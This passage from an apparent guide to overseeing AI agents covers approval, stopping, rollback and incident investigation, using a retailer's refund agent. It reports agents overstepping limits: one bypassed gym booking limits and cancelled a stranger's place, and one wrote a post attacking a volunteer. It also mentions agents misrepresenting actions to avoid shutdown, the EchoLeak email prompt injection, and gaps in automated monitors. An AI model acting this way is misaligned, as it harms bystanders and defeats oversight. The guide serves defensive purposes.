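Automation bias grows as the agent proves reliable, so reducing the number of approval requests doesn't prevent it. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked an AI system's work at first, but stopped after seeing that it did a good job. A visible failure seems to restore attention only briefly. In their experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people,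 so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the requests altogether or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. The high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are for safe actions.

Experienced users more often let the agent run without asking for approval, but they also interrupt it more, according to a separate Anthropic study of millions of interactions reported in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. A summary by jc-aiwiki says that new users use automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and the most experienced users in over 40%, while interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns. Experienced users may have learned to watch for trouble instead of checking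 each step, but the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

If refund approvers caught errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers, the $200 threshold would be hard to justify. Lowering the catch rate in the calculation above from 70% to 13.6% raises the refund amount at which a check pays for itself from $143 to $735. Refund approvers may do much better than the testers because they know the work and see one request every half hour rather than dozens in a session, but the retailer has to measure their catch rate to find out.

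### Can an approver make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that they legitimise flawed systems, because people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say, although that person rarely corrects it. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

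In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux replies that unreliable overseers are a problem of institutional design. Democracies have long assumed that officials make mistakes or have bad incentives, and have built checks on them. Laux would apply the same distrust to people who oversee AI. On this view, the retailer should keep its approvers but have someone else review their decisions.

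Another argument for human review is that people know things the system doesn't. Participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw a result, and some had preferences they hadn't thought to mention. No automated check could have supplied this information. This is a good argument for involving people in setting an agent's task, but a weaker one for having them approve hundreds of similar payments.

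Green wrote about government algorithms before agents were common, but the objection applies to any deployer that gives an agent a riskier task because a person will approve its actions. Laux's reply doesn't remove the need for evidence, since a second reviewer may be as inattentive as the first. If the retailer wants to raise its threshold from $200 to $500 or let the agent handle new kinds of claims, it should first show that its approvers catch errors.

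### Testing the approvers

IMDA recommends tracking the override rate, which is how often people reject or change an agent's proposals, and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean that approvers agree to everything or that the agent is nearly always right. A short response time may mean that the approver is tired or that the case is easy. IMDA also suggests looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

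To measure response time, the retailer must log when the approver opens each request. The agent submitted the blender refund 17 minutes before the approval, but the request may have spent most of that time in a queue. If an approver regularly decides within 15 seconds, they are probably not comparing photographs. But longer reviews are not always better. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect.

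Planting errors is a direct way to measure what approvers catch. Every second day for 60 days, the retailer adds a false request to the queue, such as one with a photograph of a different blender or an amount above the price paid. The payment tool blocks these requests even if an approver accepts them, so no money is paid out. Staff know about the tests but not which requests are false.

Suppose they catch 21 of the 30 planted errors, a rate of 70%. With so few tests, the true rate could be quite different. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range:

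(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.7, n is the number of planted errors, 30, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.677 ± 0.156, or about 52% to 83%. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would require some 320 planted errors, which would take nearly two years at this pace.

The results are even less precise for individuals. If three approvers each receive ten planted errors and one of them catches seven, the interval for that person's catch rate runs from 40% to 89%. The retailer should use the figures to improve the request screen and the training before using them to judge anyone.

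The retailer can combine the catch rate with the override rate to estimate how many real errors approvers missed. Approvers handle 3,000 real requests in the 60 days. Suppose they correctly reject 42, an override rate of only 1.4%. If they caught 70% of the real errors, there were 60 and they missed 18. The ends of the catch rate's interval give a range of about 9 to 39 missed errors. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and difficulty varies widely. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 8% of hidden defects on one task and 75% on another. The retailer should therefore model its planted errors on past mistakes and report the results for each type of error.

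It also has to count sound requests that approvers reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 30 planted errors.

Showing approvers the results of their decisions may improve their later ones. In the same experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round. They then saw how their solutions had performed and fixed 51% in the second, though their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

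### Keeping the skill to judge

An alert approver may still lack the skill to judge a case. The Government of Canada treats maintaining such skills as a precondition for meaningful oversight. The evidence that delegating work to agents erodes these skills is more limited than the evidence on missed errors. It includes self-reports, such as one student's remark to Dissanayake and colleagues that AI had sped up their work but left their coding skills rusty, a loss the researchers did not measure.

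Because the retailer's agent handles the easy cases, new approvers have less chance to learn what normal damage looks like. Staff used to learn this from hundreds of cheap kettles and toasters. New approvers see only refunds above $200, each with a proposed answer attached.

The 20 requests a week that staff decide without seeing the agent's answer help to prevent this. They should include small claims and refusals, and newer staff should take a larger share. When a person and the agent disagree, an experienced colleague decides the case without knowing who gave which answer. As the Canadian guide points out, the comparison may show that either the staff or the agent needs retraining. At four minutes each, the 20 requests take 80 minutes a week.

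Approvers can also gradually start treating a recommendation as a decision. The guide advises departments to monitor for this and to make it obvious whether an agent is suggesting an action or taking it. A button labelled "Pay $240" makes this clearer than one labelled "Continue".

### When watching works better than approving

A human-on-the-loop works better than an approver if each mistake costs little, staff can correct it, and the supervisor can react before the losses add up. The possible loss is roughly the agent's actions per hour times the supervisor's reaction time in hours times the average amount per action. The refund agent pays about 40 small refunds an hour, so a supervisor who needs ten minutes to notice a fault and pause the agent could let through six or seven faulty refunds, or about $330. Approving all 950 small refunds in advance would take 63 staff hours a day.

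Monitoring also reveals patterns that an approver handling one case at a time would miss. Twenty claims with the same photograph might each look convincing to a different approver, but they would stand out on a supervisor's screen that groups similar claims.

If an action does all its damage at once, a human should approve it in advance, or the agent should not have the tool. For example, if an agent can delete a customer database in one call, a supervisor watching the agent who reacts in ten seconds is too late to prevent the loss.

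An automated check can take over some routine approvals, but its errors differ from people's, so a deployer has to measure them separately. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

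The retailer combines these arrangements. Approvers review refunds above $200 and smaller ones with warning signs, such as a third damage claim within a month, before the agent can issue them. A shift supervisor watches the rest and can pause the agent. If 30 small claims a day have warning signs, approvers have 80 requests to review instead of 50, and reviewing all 80 takes 5 hours 20 minutes.

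## Pausing, stopping and reversing an agent

When a shift supervisor pauses the refund agent, it makes no new payments. But refunds that the payment system has already accepted still go out, the supplier's sub-agent may keep working, and customers keep any money the agent sent them by mistake. These problems require other interventions, each with its own side effects.

### Six ways to intervene

The Digital Transformation Agency expects authorised staff to be able to adjust, pause or stop an agent if risks emerge. A deployer has to decide who these people are and what each of them may do. The retailer's arrangements look like this:

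| Intervention | Who can trigger it | Work in progress | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a task | The approver or reviewer handling the case | The agent continues with new instructions | Steps already taken; all other cases |
| Pausing | Shift supervisor, or an automatic rule | The harness saves each open case and makes no more calls | Credentials; sub-agents; jobs that other systems have accepted |
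| Narrowing permissions | Head of customer service, or an automatic rule | Cases within the new limits continue, and the rest wait for staff | Earlier payments; errors within the new limits |
| Revoking credentials | Cybersecurity team | The next tool call fails, perhaps halfway through a case | The running program; jobs that other systems have accepted |
| Shutting down | Head of customer service or cybersecurity team | The harness loses anything it hasn't saved | Credentials, which still work for anyone with a copy |
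| Rollback | Product team, with the owner's consent | Staff may have to redo sound work | Payments, emails and disclosures |

An operator who shuts down an agent still needs to revoke its key, because a thief who copied the key can still use it to pay refunds. Revoking the key without shutting down the program also stops the agent from paying refunds, but the program may keep sending requests and fill the log with refusals.

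Any shift supervisor may pause the agent without asking permission, but only the head of customer service or their deputy may restart it. The rule for restarting is stricter because a premature restart resumes the losses, whereas a needless pause only delays some refunds.

### Why the stop mechanism lies outside the agent

A message telling an agent to stop reaches the model as text, like any other instruction. The agent may not process it until the current step ends, and may then misread it or give more weight to an earlier instruction. ASD's ACSC also warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop, and that enforcement must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

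An agent can also stop too readily. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on a stranger's instructions. The stranger had only changed their display name to match the owner's. A stop button behind the staff login avoids this, because ordinary software, rather than the agent, checks who is pressing it.

The harness is outside the model, but it can crash or get stuck in a loop, so the retailer needs a second stop in the payment system. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to set minimum technical requirements for kill switches and to map the switches to operational controls. For the refund agent, the retailer could require the payment tool to start refusing all the agent's calls within 60 seconds of the button press, even if the harness has crashed. The matching operational control is an entry in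 the policy decision point.

Some suppliers separate the stop mechanism from the agent even further. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes NVIDIA Sentry, a hardware design that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. NVIDIA says it takes milliseconds to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its boundary. This separation makes sense for an agent that could attack the computer it runs on. A refund agent that can reach money only through the payment tool needs a reliable block at that tool more than special hardware.

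### Following a stop through the system

Suppose a supervisor presses the button at 14:30. The policy decision point then denies every call from refund-agent-01. The agent makes a call every 8.6 seconds on average, so the block takes effect almost immediately. The block fails if a tool relies on a stored approval instead of requesting a new decision, as in the Five Eyes scenario of the compromised scheduling component.

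If the agent is merely faulty, the retailer can let a payment already in progress finish, which leaves fewer half-finished cases to repair. If an attacker controls the agent, staff should block everything immediately and repair those cases later.

The cybersecurity team then revokes the agent's key and its credentials for open cases. Some systems check only a credential's signature and expiry date, not whether the issuer has revoked it, so they accept a revoked credential until it expires. The refund agent's case credentials last at most 15 minutes, which limits this delay.

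Sub-agents have their own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a "legal kill switch" that the parties agree on in their contract. It invalidates every credential derived, directly or indirectly, from the revoked one. The retailer can trace these credentials because each grant refers to the one before it. The paper acknowledges that staff may still have to stop each sub-agent separately. The photograph checker runs on the supplier's servers, so revoking its access stops it from fetching more photographs but not from processing those it already has.

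Next, staff should hold any jobs waiting in other systems, such as accepted payments, scheduled emails and automatic retries. They should not delete these jobs, because some belong to valid refunds and all of them are evidence. Retries are easy to overlook, but a program might repeat a refused payment every few minutes and succeed as soon as the agent's access returns.

Finally, staff look for half-finished transactions. If the log shows the start of a payment but no outcome, the payment may or may not have gone through, so staff check the payment system before anyone pays again. They also run the nightly reconciliation early to find any other mismatches.

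A paused agent may also resume with outdated information. If it read the kettle order at 14:29 and a clerk settled the complaint with a replacement at 15:10, the agent could resume at 16:00 and refund the $48 as well. The harness should therefore restart interrupted cases from the first step, with new credentials. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in closed-off environments called sandboxes, issues new credentials when a sandbox restarts and invalidates the old ones.

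### When an uncertain agent should halt

ASD's ACSC recommends that agents stop and ask by default when they are uncertain, but this works only if something detects the uncertainty. Developers typically train language models to produce text that people rate highly rather than to identify questions beyond their knowledge, so a model may give a plausible answer when it should have stopped.

The retailer therefore defines uncertainty through conditions that software can check: a missing delivery record, two sources with different prices, a tool that times out, or a type of claim that the policy doesn't cover. If any of these occurs, the harness halts the case and sends it to staff, however confident the model's answer sounds. If 3% of requests meet one of the conditions, staff get 30 extra cases a day, or two hours' work at four minutes each.

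One broken tool does not have to stop the whole service. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends fallbacks for tool calls that fail, time out or return something unexpected, and ASD's ACSC recommends "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some of its functions when others fail. If the photograph check failed, the refund agent could still handle parcels the courier has recorded as lost, while damage claims waited.

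Halting is a safe default only if the agent stops in a safe state. Delaying a refund by an hour usually does little harm. But if an agent takes a server offline to install a patch and halts halfway, the server stays offline. Such an agent should finish installing the patch or restore the previous version before it stops.

### The draft-only agent that closed tickets

The Government of Canada gives two versions of its hypothetical case about the draft-only service agent. In both, tickets close during a surge in demand because the ticketing system marks them as resolved after certain replies or transfers.

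In the first version, the team has not prepared for this. Some clients receive incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases. In the second version, the agent has a short list of permitted actions and cannot send final replies or change a ticket's status. Some tickets close anyway, but anything resembling a closure automatically pauses the agent, and employees reopen the affected tickets using a simple procedure they tested before launch.

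The draft-only permission did not prevent the closures because they were a side effect in another system. A monitor that checked only the agent's calls for a "close ticket" command could have missed them. The automatic pause worked because it also covered closures that the agent triggered indirectly. The retailer should check its own tools for similar side effects, such as whether emailing a customer also closes the case.

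The case is easier than many real ones because staff can reopen a ticket, although a client who received a "resolved" notice may already have given up. The illustration includes no times or case numbers, so readers can't tell from it how many tickets would close before such a pause took effect.

### What rollback can restore

A deployer may need to roll back the agent, the data it changed, or both. To return an agent to known-good behaviour, as ASD's ACSC recommends, the retailer needs earlier versions of the agent's instructions, tool settings and memory, as well as the same model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. Restoring only the instructions might not help. For example, if the agent pays too many claims because its memory contains a false note that a courier often damages glass, the note will keep influencing its decisions.

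Data is harder to roll back because other people have also been changing it. Restoring last night's copy of the order database would remove the agent's errors, but also every order customers have placed since. The retailer can instead use the log to reverse only the agent's changes, if the log contains the old value of each changed field.

Reversing a change may not undo its consequences. If a stock system has ordered replacement kettles because of a wrong entry, correcting the entry doesn't cancel the purchase. IMDA mentions contracts and sales as changes that are hard to reverse because they create further obligations.

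Rollback can also introduce an error. If it resets the order to "not refunded" in the database after the money has left, a clerk could pay the customer again. Staff should compare the restored records with the payment system before they restart the agent. The Digital Transformation Agency includes automatic rollback among its fail-safes and wants these to be auditable, so the retailer should log each change a rollback makes.

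### Actions that nobody can undo

When departments cannot fully undo an agent's action, the Government of Canada advises them to use previews, human approvals and clear ways to correct the result, such as withdrawing it, adjusting it or notifying people. It also calls for legal reviews to identify uses for which an agent would be inappropriate because nobody could undo its actions.

A preview shows what an agent would do before it acts. After changing the refund policy, the retailer could run the agent on yesterday's requests with the payment and email tools switched off. If the agent refused twice as many claims as before, staff could correct the instructions before any customer received a decision under the new policy.

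Delaying an action gives staff time to cancel it. The retailer could hold each small refund for three hours before sending it to the bank. If staff detected a fault and stopped the agent within three hours of the first faulty refund, they could cancel every faulty payment. Few customers would mind the delay, because card refunds often take days to arrive. The retailer would also have to delay the email about the refund, or customers would hear about refunds that staff later cancelled.

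After the money has left, the retailer can only take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets some of the harm. It can ask customers to return wrong refunds, but this is slow. Contacting 89 customers about $50 each, at 20 minutes per customer, would take about 30 hours and cost $890 at $30 an hour. If half of them returned the money, the retailer would recover $2,225. The requests would also annoy customers over a mistake the agent made.

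Disclosures are harder to reverse. If the agent emails one customer's address and purchases to another, the retailer can ask the recipient to delete the message and tell the person affected, but it can't make the recipient forget what they read. Compensation helps little here, so the software limits on what the agent may read and whom it may email matter more.

### What a fault costs before the agent stops

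Suppose a fault makes every refund that needs no approval wrong, while the number and size of refunds stay the same. The agent pays 950 of these a day, or 39.6 an hour, averaging $50. If staff take two hours to detect the fault and 15 minutes to stop the agent, the loss is

39.6 payments per hour × 2.25 hours × $50 ≈ $4,450,

from about 89 payments. The table shows how much several changes would save if nobody returned any money. The caps apply to each hour from the start of the fault.

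| Change | Wrong payments | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | $4,450 | – |
| Stop in 1 minute instead of 15 | 80 | $3,990 | $460 |
| Detect in 30 minutes instead of two hours | 30 | $1,480 | $2,970 |
| Both of these | 20 | $1,020 | $3,430 |
| Cap of $2,500 an hour | 89 | $4,450 | $0 |
| Cap of $1,000 an hour | 50 | $2,490 | $1,960 |
| Three-hour delay before payment | 0 | $0 | $4,450 |

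Each minute costs about $33, whether staff spend it detecting the fault or stopping the agent. Detection takes most of the time, so the retailer gains more from better monitoring than from a faster stop button.

The $2,500 cap saves nothing because the agent normally pays about $1,980 an hour and the fault doesn't raise that amount. The $1,000 cap reduces the loss, but it would send about 470 refunds to staff on an ordinary day. At four minutes each, that is 31 hours of work, costing $940. This cap would pay for itself only if a fault like this happened about every second day.

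The higher cap helps limit losses from a different fault. If the agent raised every small refund to just under $200, it would pay out about $17,800 in the same 2.25 hours. The $2,500 cap would reduce that to about $7,000. The agent would reach the cap after 19 minutes, and if this triggered an alert and staff stopped the agent 15 minutes later, the loss would be $2,500.

### Stop drills

The 15 minutes in this calculation are a guess until the retailer has tested how long it takes to stop the agent. ASD's ACSC recommends testing the procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an agent's compromise. The Government of Canada suggests measuring time to pause, time to fix and the number of affected cases to give managers quick proof that safeguards work.

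The retailer rehearses every three months on a test copy of the system, with a payment queue and a connection to the supplier's test service. The product team introduces a fault during a night shift without telling the supervisor when. In the first drill, the screen shows "paused" 40 seconds after the alert, but the photograph checker keeps working for another six minutes, and the last queued payment leaves after 11 minutes. The time to pause is therefore 11 minutes, because that is when the harm ended.

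The time to repair runs until staff have corrected the last affected case. Staff should find the cases from the records, as they would in practice, and then compare their list with the faulty cases that the product team planted. If they find only 17 out of 20, then in a real incident they would have missed the errors affecting three customers and left them uncorrected.

A drill should also include a restart and a stop order from someone without authority, which the system should refuse. At least one drill should take place while the head of customer service is on holiday, because the deputy may never have used the controls.

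A few successful drills are only limited evidence that stops work reliably. If stops failed a quarter of the time, the retailer would still have about a 6% chance of ten successes in a row. Changes to the agent's tools or suppliers make earlier results less relevant, so the retailer repeats the drill after each major change.

### The cost of stopping a service people depend on

People may hesitate to press a button that interrupts an important service. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that terminating an agent in a high-stakes setting can be impractical or cause significant economic loss. The refund agent receives about 42 requests an hour. If a person needs ten minutes to decide each request, stopping the agent for an hour creates seven hours of work, costing about $210.

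A fault that affects every small refund costs about $1,980 an hour. If staff suspect such a fault, stopping the agent for an hour is worthwhile when the chance that they are right is more than about one in ten. The retailer should agree on a threshold like this in advance, so that a supervisor who stops the agent on a reasonable suspicion doesn't have to defend the decision if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

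The calculation assumes that seven trained people are available. IMDA warns that staff may no longer know how to carry out critical processes by hand when an agent fails. Deciding 20 practice requests a week helps staff keep some of the skill, but it doesn't ensure that seven of them are working at night. The retailer therefore plans a partial fallback, in which the agent loses the payment tool but continues to collect orders and photographs, and staff pay urgent claims first. If an attacker may control the agent, even this is too risky, and customers have to wait.

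A benefits office would need a stronger fallback than a shop would, because a family without money for food can't wait over a weekend for a payment. The office's plan for stopping the agent should include enough trained staff to make emergency payments, or the office should not depend on the agent for them.

### Retiring an agent

A retired agent should not be able to start again, and planning for its retirement begins before anyone switches it off. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires agencies following the standard to define which parts they are shutting down, analyse the impact on services, and tell employees, partners and users about the schedule and the alternatives. For the refund agent, the analysis might show that the finance department relies on its daily summary.

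The retailer first stops giving the agent new requests and lets it finish the open ones. It then revokes the agent's credentials, ends the supplier's access and removes the scheduled jobs. It keeps the agent's entry in the agent register but marks it "retired", so that anyone who finds the name in an old log can look up who owned the agent.

The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to shut down each agent's processes, decommission its memory, and remove or repurpose the tools, logs and resources unique to it. But *Statement 41* in its main standard requires them to preserve compliance records for future audits and inquiries. The retailer can satisfy both requirements by moving the records to an archive before it wipes the agent's storage. The archived records keep their existing retention periods.

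The agent's memory has no such retention period. The agent kept notes about customers and couriers to do its work, and another agent that inherited them could repeat its mistakes. The retailer deletes the notes, including copies in backups and on the supplier's servers, unless they are needed for an open dispute or investigation.

The cybersecurity team then tries to make a payment in the test system with the old key, expecting a refusal. A month later, it searches the access records for refund-agent-01. Any new attempt to sign in means that the team overlooked a scheduled job that still uses the key or that someone else has a copy of it.

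## Investigating what went wrong

After stopping a faulty agent, staff need to find out why it failed, or the fault may return when they restart it. An investigator preserves the records, reconstructs the sequence of events, finds the step where things went wrong and establishes who or what authorised it. The organisation then notifies the people affected and changes its controls.

In an invented case, a customer buys a $320 mixer set and reports that one part, a $32 whisk, arrived bent. The refund agent proposes to refund the whole $320, an approver agrees, and the payment goes out. The retailer has overpaid by $288. Reconciliation finds no discrepancy, because every system records the same $320 refund. Five weeks later, a clerk notices that the customer is still ordering attachments for the mixer.

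### Preserving the records

The retailer still has the text the model received, but its software will delete that text after 60 days, so the investigator first suspends deletion for this case. They also copy the payment record, the approval request, the refund policy in force that day, the agent's instructions and the version of the model. Copying the agent's memory is urgent because every new case can change it.

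Suppliers may delete their records sooner. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Under either arrangement, the supplier would probably have no record of the mixer case after five weeks. The paper recommends longer retention where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent can make purchases.

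Shutting an agent down can also destroy evidence. In February 2026, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular Python project. Gizmodo reports that a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, and that a blog post about him then appeared. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the agent had written the post to attack him. The agent's operator later deleted the virtual machine and server it ran on. This stopped the agent but probably removed the best evidence of why it wrote the post. The agent had switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could have supplied a complete record.

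### Rebuilding the sequence

Ezell and colleagues group the causes of incidents into three types. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a malicious email. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted.

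For the mixer, the investigator lists possible causes and the evidence that would support each:

| Possible cause | Heading | Evidence to check |
|---|---|---|
| New policy wording no longer mentions parts of a set | System | Policy text and change log |
| The harness cut off the list of part prices | System | What went into and came out of the harness |
| The order system returned only the price of the set | Contextual | The tool's raw result and version |
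| The customer did not say which part was bent | Contextual | Customer's message and photograph |
| The model overlooked the $32 price | Cognitive (observation) | Full text sent to the model, and its reply |
| The model applied the rule for complete sets | Cognitive (understanding) | Rule named in the decision record |
| The model settled on $32 but entered $320 | Cognitive (action) | Decision record beside the payment call |

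Suppose the model's input included the $32 price, and the decision record lists the rule for complete sets. The change log shows that someone shortened the policy a week before the refund and dropped the sentence about parts. The model misunderstood the case, but the retailer's edit probably made that more likely. Ezell and colleagues likewise treat cognitive errors as the immediate causes of an incident, and system and contextual factors as the causes of those errors.

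Outsiders rarely get enough evidence to fully explain an agent's failure. Ezell and colleagues examined EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

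### Finding the step at which the outcome became wrong

The retailer lost its money at the payment step, but the payment tool only carried out the instructions it received. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the visible symptom may result from an earlier error.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a test for the decisive error. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow from the correction. The error at step t is decisive if

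Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0.

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts. For the mixer, that is the step where the agent applied the wrong rule.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would locate the failure later, at the point where it became inevitable. If a later component is meant to catch a mistake, the run can still recover until that component misses it. By this logic, the decisive step was the approval.

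The retailer should record both steps, because each needs a different fix. Naming only the approver in the report could make that person a scapegoat for a badly edited policy, and if the report named only the agent, nobody would ask why the approval request didn't show the price of the whisk.

The investigator can test the explanation by re-running the case many times in a test copy. If the agent proposes $320 in 14 of 20 runs with the shortened policy, and in none of 20 with the old wording, the edit is very likely a cause. The test must use the same model version and settings, which is why Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include them.

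### How well can models find the decisive step?

Investigating failures by hand is slow. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

The researchers then asked language models to do the same. The best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the right agent and 14.2% in identifying the right step. On failures from a carefully hand-built system, the best method found the right step less than 9% of the time.

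One reason was missing evidence. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from such logs. They built a new benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with full inputs, tool records and system settings. Removing some of this evidence showed how much it had helped:

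| Evidence available to the model | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace, plus re-running parts of the task | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In these tests, the model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, its accuracy on full traces fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. The retailer would often know the correct refund by the time it investigates, so its situation is closer to the tests that gave the higher figures.

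Even with the best evidence, the model identified the wrong step two times out of three. An investigator can use its answer to decide where to look first, but has to check it. Identifying the right agent is easier but often less useful. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a prediction can have the right agent but the wrong step, because one agent may act many times. In the mixer case, refund-agent-01 took nearly every step, so identifying it would help the retailer very little.

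Chen and colleagues compared models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The labels are also partly a matter of judgement. The experts' first labels for the step scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so some of the models' "wrong" answers may be defensible.

### What a record can prove about authority

The investigator must also establish whether anyone authorised the $320 payment. Suppose the retailer had kept a much simpler log, with only this entry:

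02:14:07, refund-agent-01, payment, $320, permitted.

The entry proves that the payment tool accepted the call. But "permitted" could mean that a person had approved the refund, that someone had set the limit wrongly, or that the tool had accepted an approval for another order. A hash chain would not show which of these had happened.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives a general criterion for this problem, covering yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether authority was valid when someone used it. Investigators can answer such a question from a record only if the record contains a typing and a relation. The typing assigns each event to a category that the relevant rule uses, such as "human approval". The relation is the connection the answer depends on, such as the link between an approval and a payment.

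| What the log adds to the entry | What the investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The tool accepted a $320 payment |
| Typing only | The payment needed approval, and someone approved something that night |
| Relation only | The payment is linked to a click by user 17, which may have been an approval or merely closed an alert |
| Both, including the order, amount and period of authority | User 17 approved this payment while entitled to do so |

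It also matters whether the approver had authority at the time. If user 17's right to approve refunds ended at 02:00 and they clicked to approve one at 02:11, a person approved the payment but no longer had the authority to do so.

Janssen applies the criterion to the EU AI Act. A simple log may meet part of the Act's recording duty without showing that a person could have intervened. For that, the record would need to show who had the power to override the agent and whether they had enough time to do so.

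The argument is close to true by definition. If an answer depends on a fact that the records neither contain nor imply, nobody can derive the answer from them. The argument still helps deployers check a log's design, because they can write down the questions they expect and see which ones their records could answer. The information doesn't all have to be in one log. A staff rota could show when user 17 was on duty, for example, and Janssen accepts information in any form that serves the same purpose.

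Janssen admits several limits. A record with both features can still be incomplete, wrongly labelled or dishonest. The criterion doesn't cover broader judgements, such as whether an agent treats customers fairly. It also can't recover events that no system captured, such as a person copying information from one screen to another. The criterion may be trivial if companies' existing records already contain both features. As of July 2026, Janssen had designed but not yet run an experiment in which three panels of experts would receive simple logs, logs with relations, or logs with both features.

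An investigator also needs to find the agent's work that led to an outcome. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record that links an outcome, such as a change to a program, to every agent session that affected it. The software creates the record at the end, because the outcome often has no identifier when the first session starts. For the retailer, this would mean adding the payment reference to the trace once the payment exists.

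Kainan and Hershman's format requires an owner's name but makes reviewers' names optional. A correctly signed record could therefore identify who is responsible for a payment without showing that anyone had approved it. Kainan and Hershman work for the software company JFrog, and they describe a design without reporting how it performs in use.

### Notifying the people affected

Before the retailer writes to the mixer customer, it searches its records for other customers affected by the same edit. Suppose it finds 26 who received too much and four whom the agent told to return a whole set to get a refund for one part. The retailer should contact these four first, because it owes them money.

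A company sometimes has to report an incident before it can fully explain it. If the agent has exposed personal data, the GDPR generally requires the company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company can send the details it has and add more later.

The people affected may never have dealt with the agent, as a case from an Australian gym shows.

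### The gym-booking agent

In August 2026, ABC News reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked an AI assistant running on OpenClaw to book his gym classes. According to Information Age, the agent got around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the booking software did not properly check who was cancelling a place, and tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list. This moved Andrew from fourth to third.

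Andrew told the agent to undo the change. It replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back". He later had it write to the software provider about the flaw. Information Age does not mention any message to the person who lost their place.

Andrew knew what the agent had done only because it told him afterwards. He could have prevented the removal if the agent had needed his approval first. The agent could not reverse it, though the gym's staff may have been able to. The most important missing control was an authorisation check in the booking software, which would have stopped the cancellation no matter who sent it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommends human review of agents' actions, especially those that may involve outside services or other people.

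Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the case Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but the evidence is weaker than that label suggests. The public account comes mainly from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age reports considerable scepticism. The booking software's logs could show whether the cancellation happened, but the public reports don't include them.

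The case also illustrates a weakness of public incident databases. The OECD's entry, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that presents the hack as fact. Ezell and colleagues had warned that such databases, which rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, lack the logs needed to identify causes. Deployers can use them to learn what kinds of incidents people report, but should be careful about drawing technical conclusions from them.

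### The deleted Replit database

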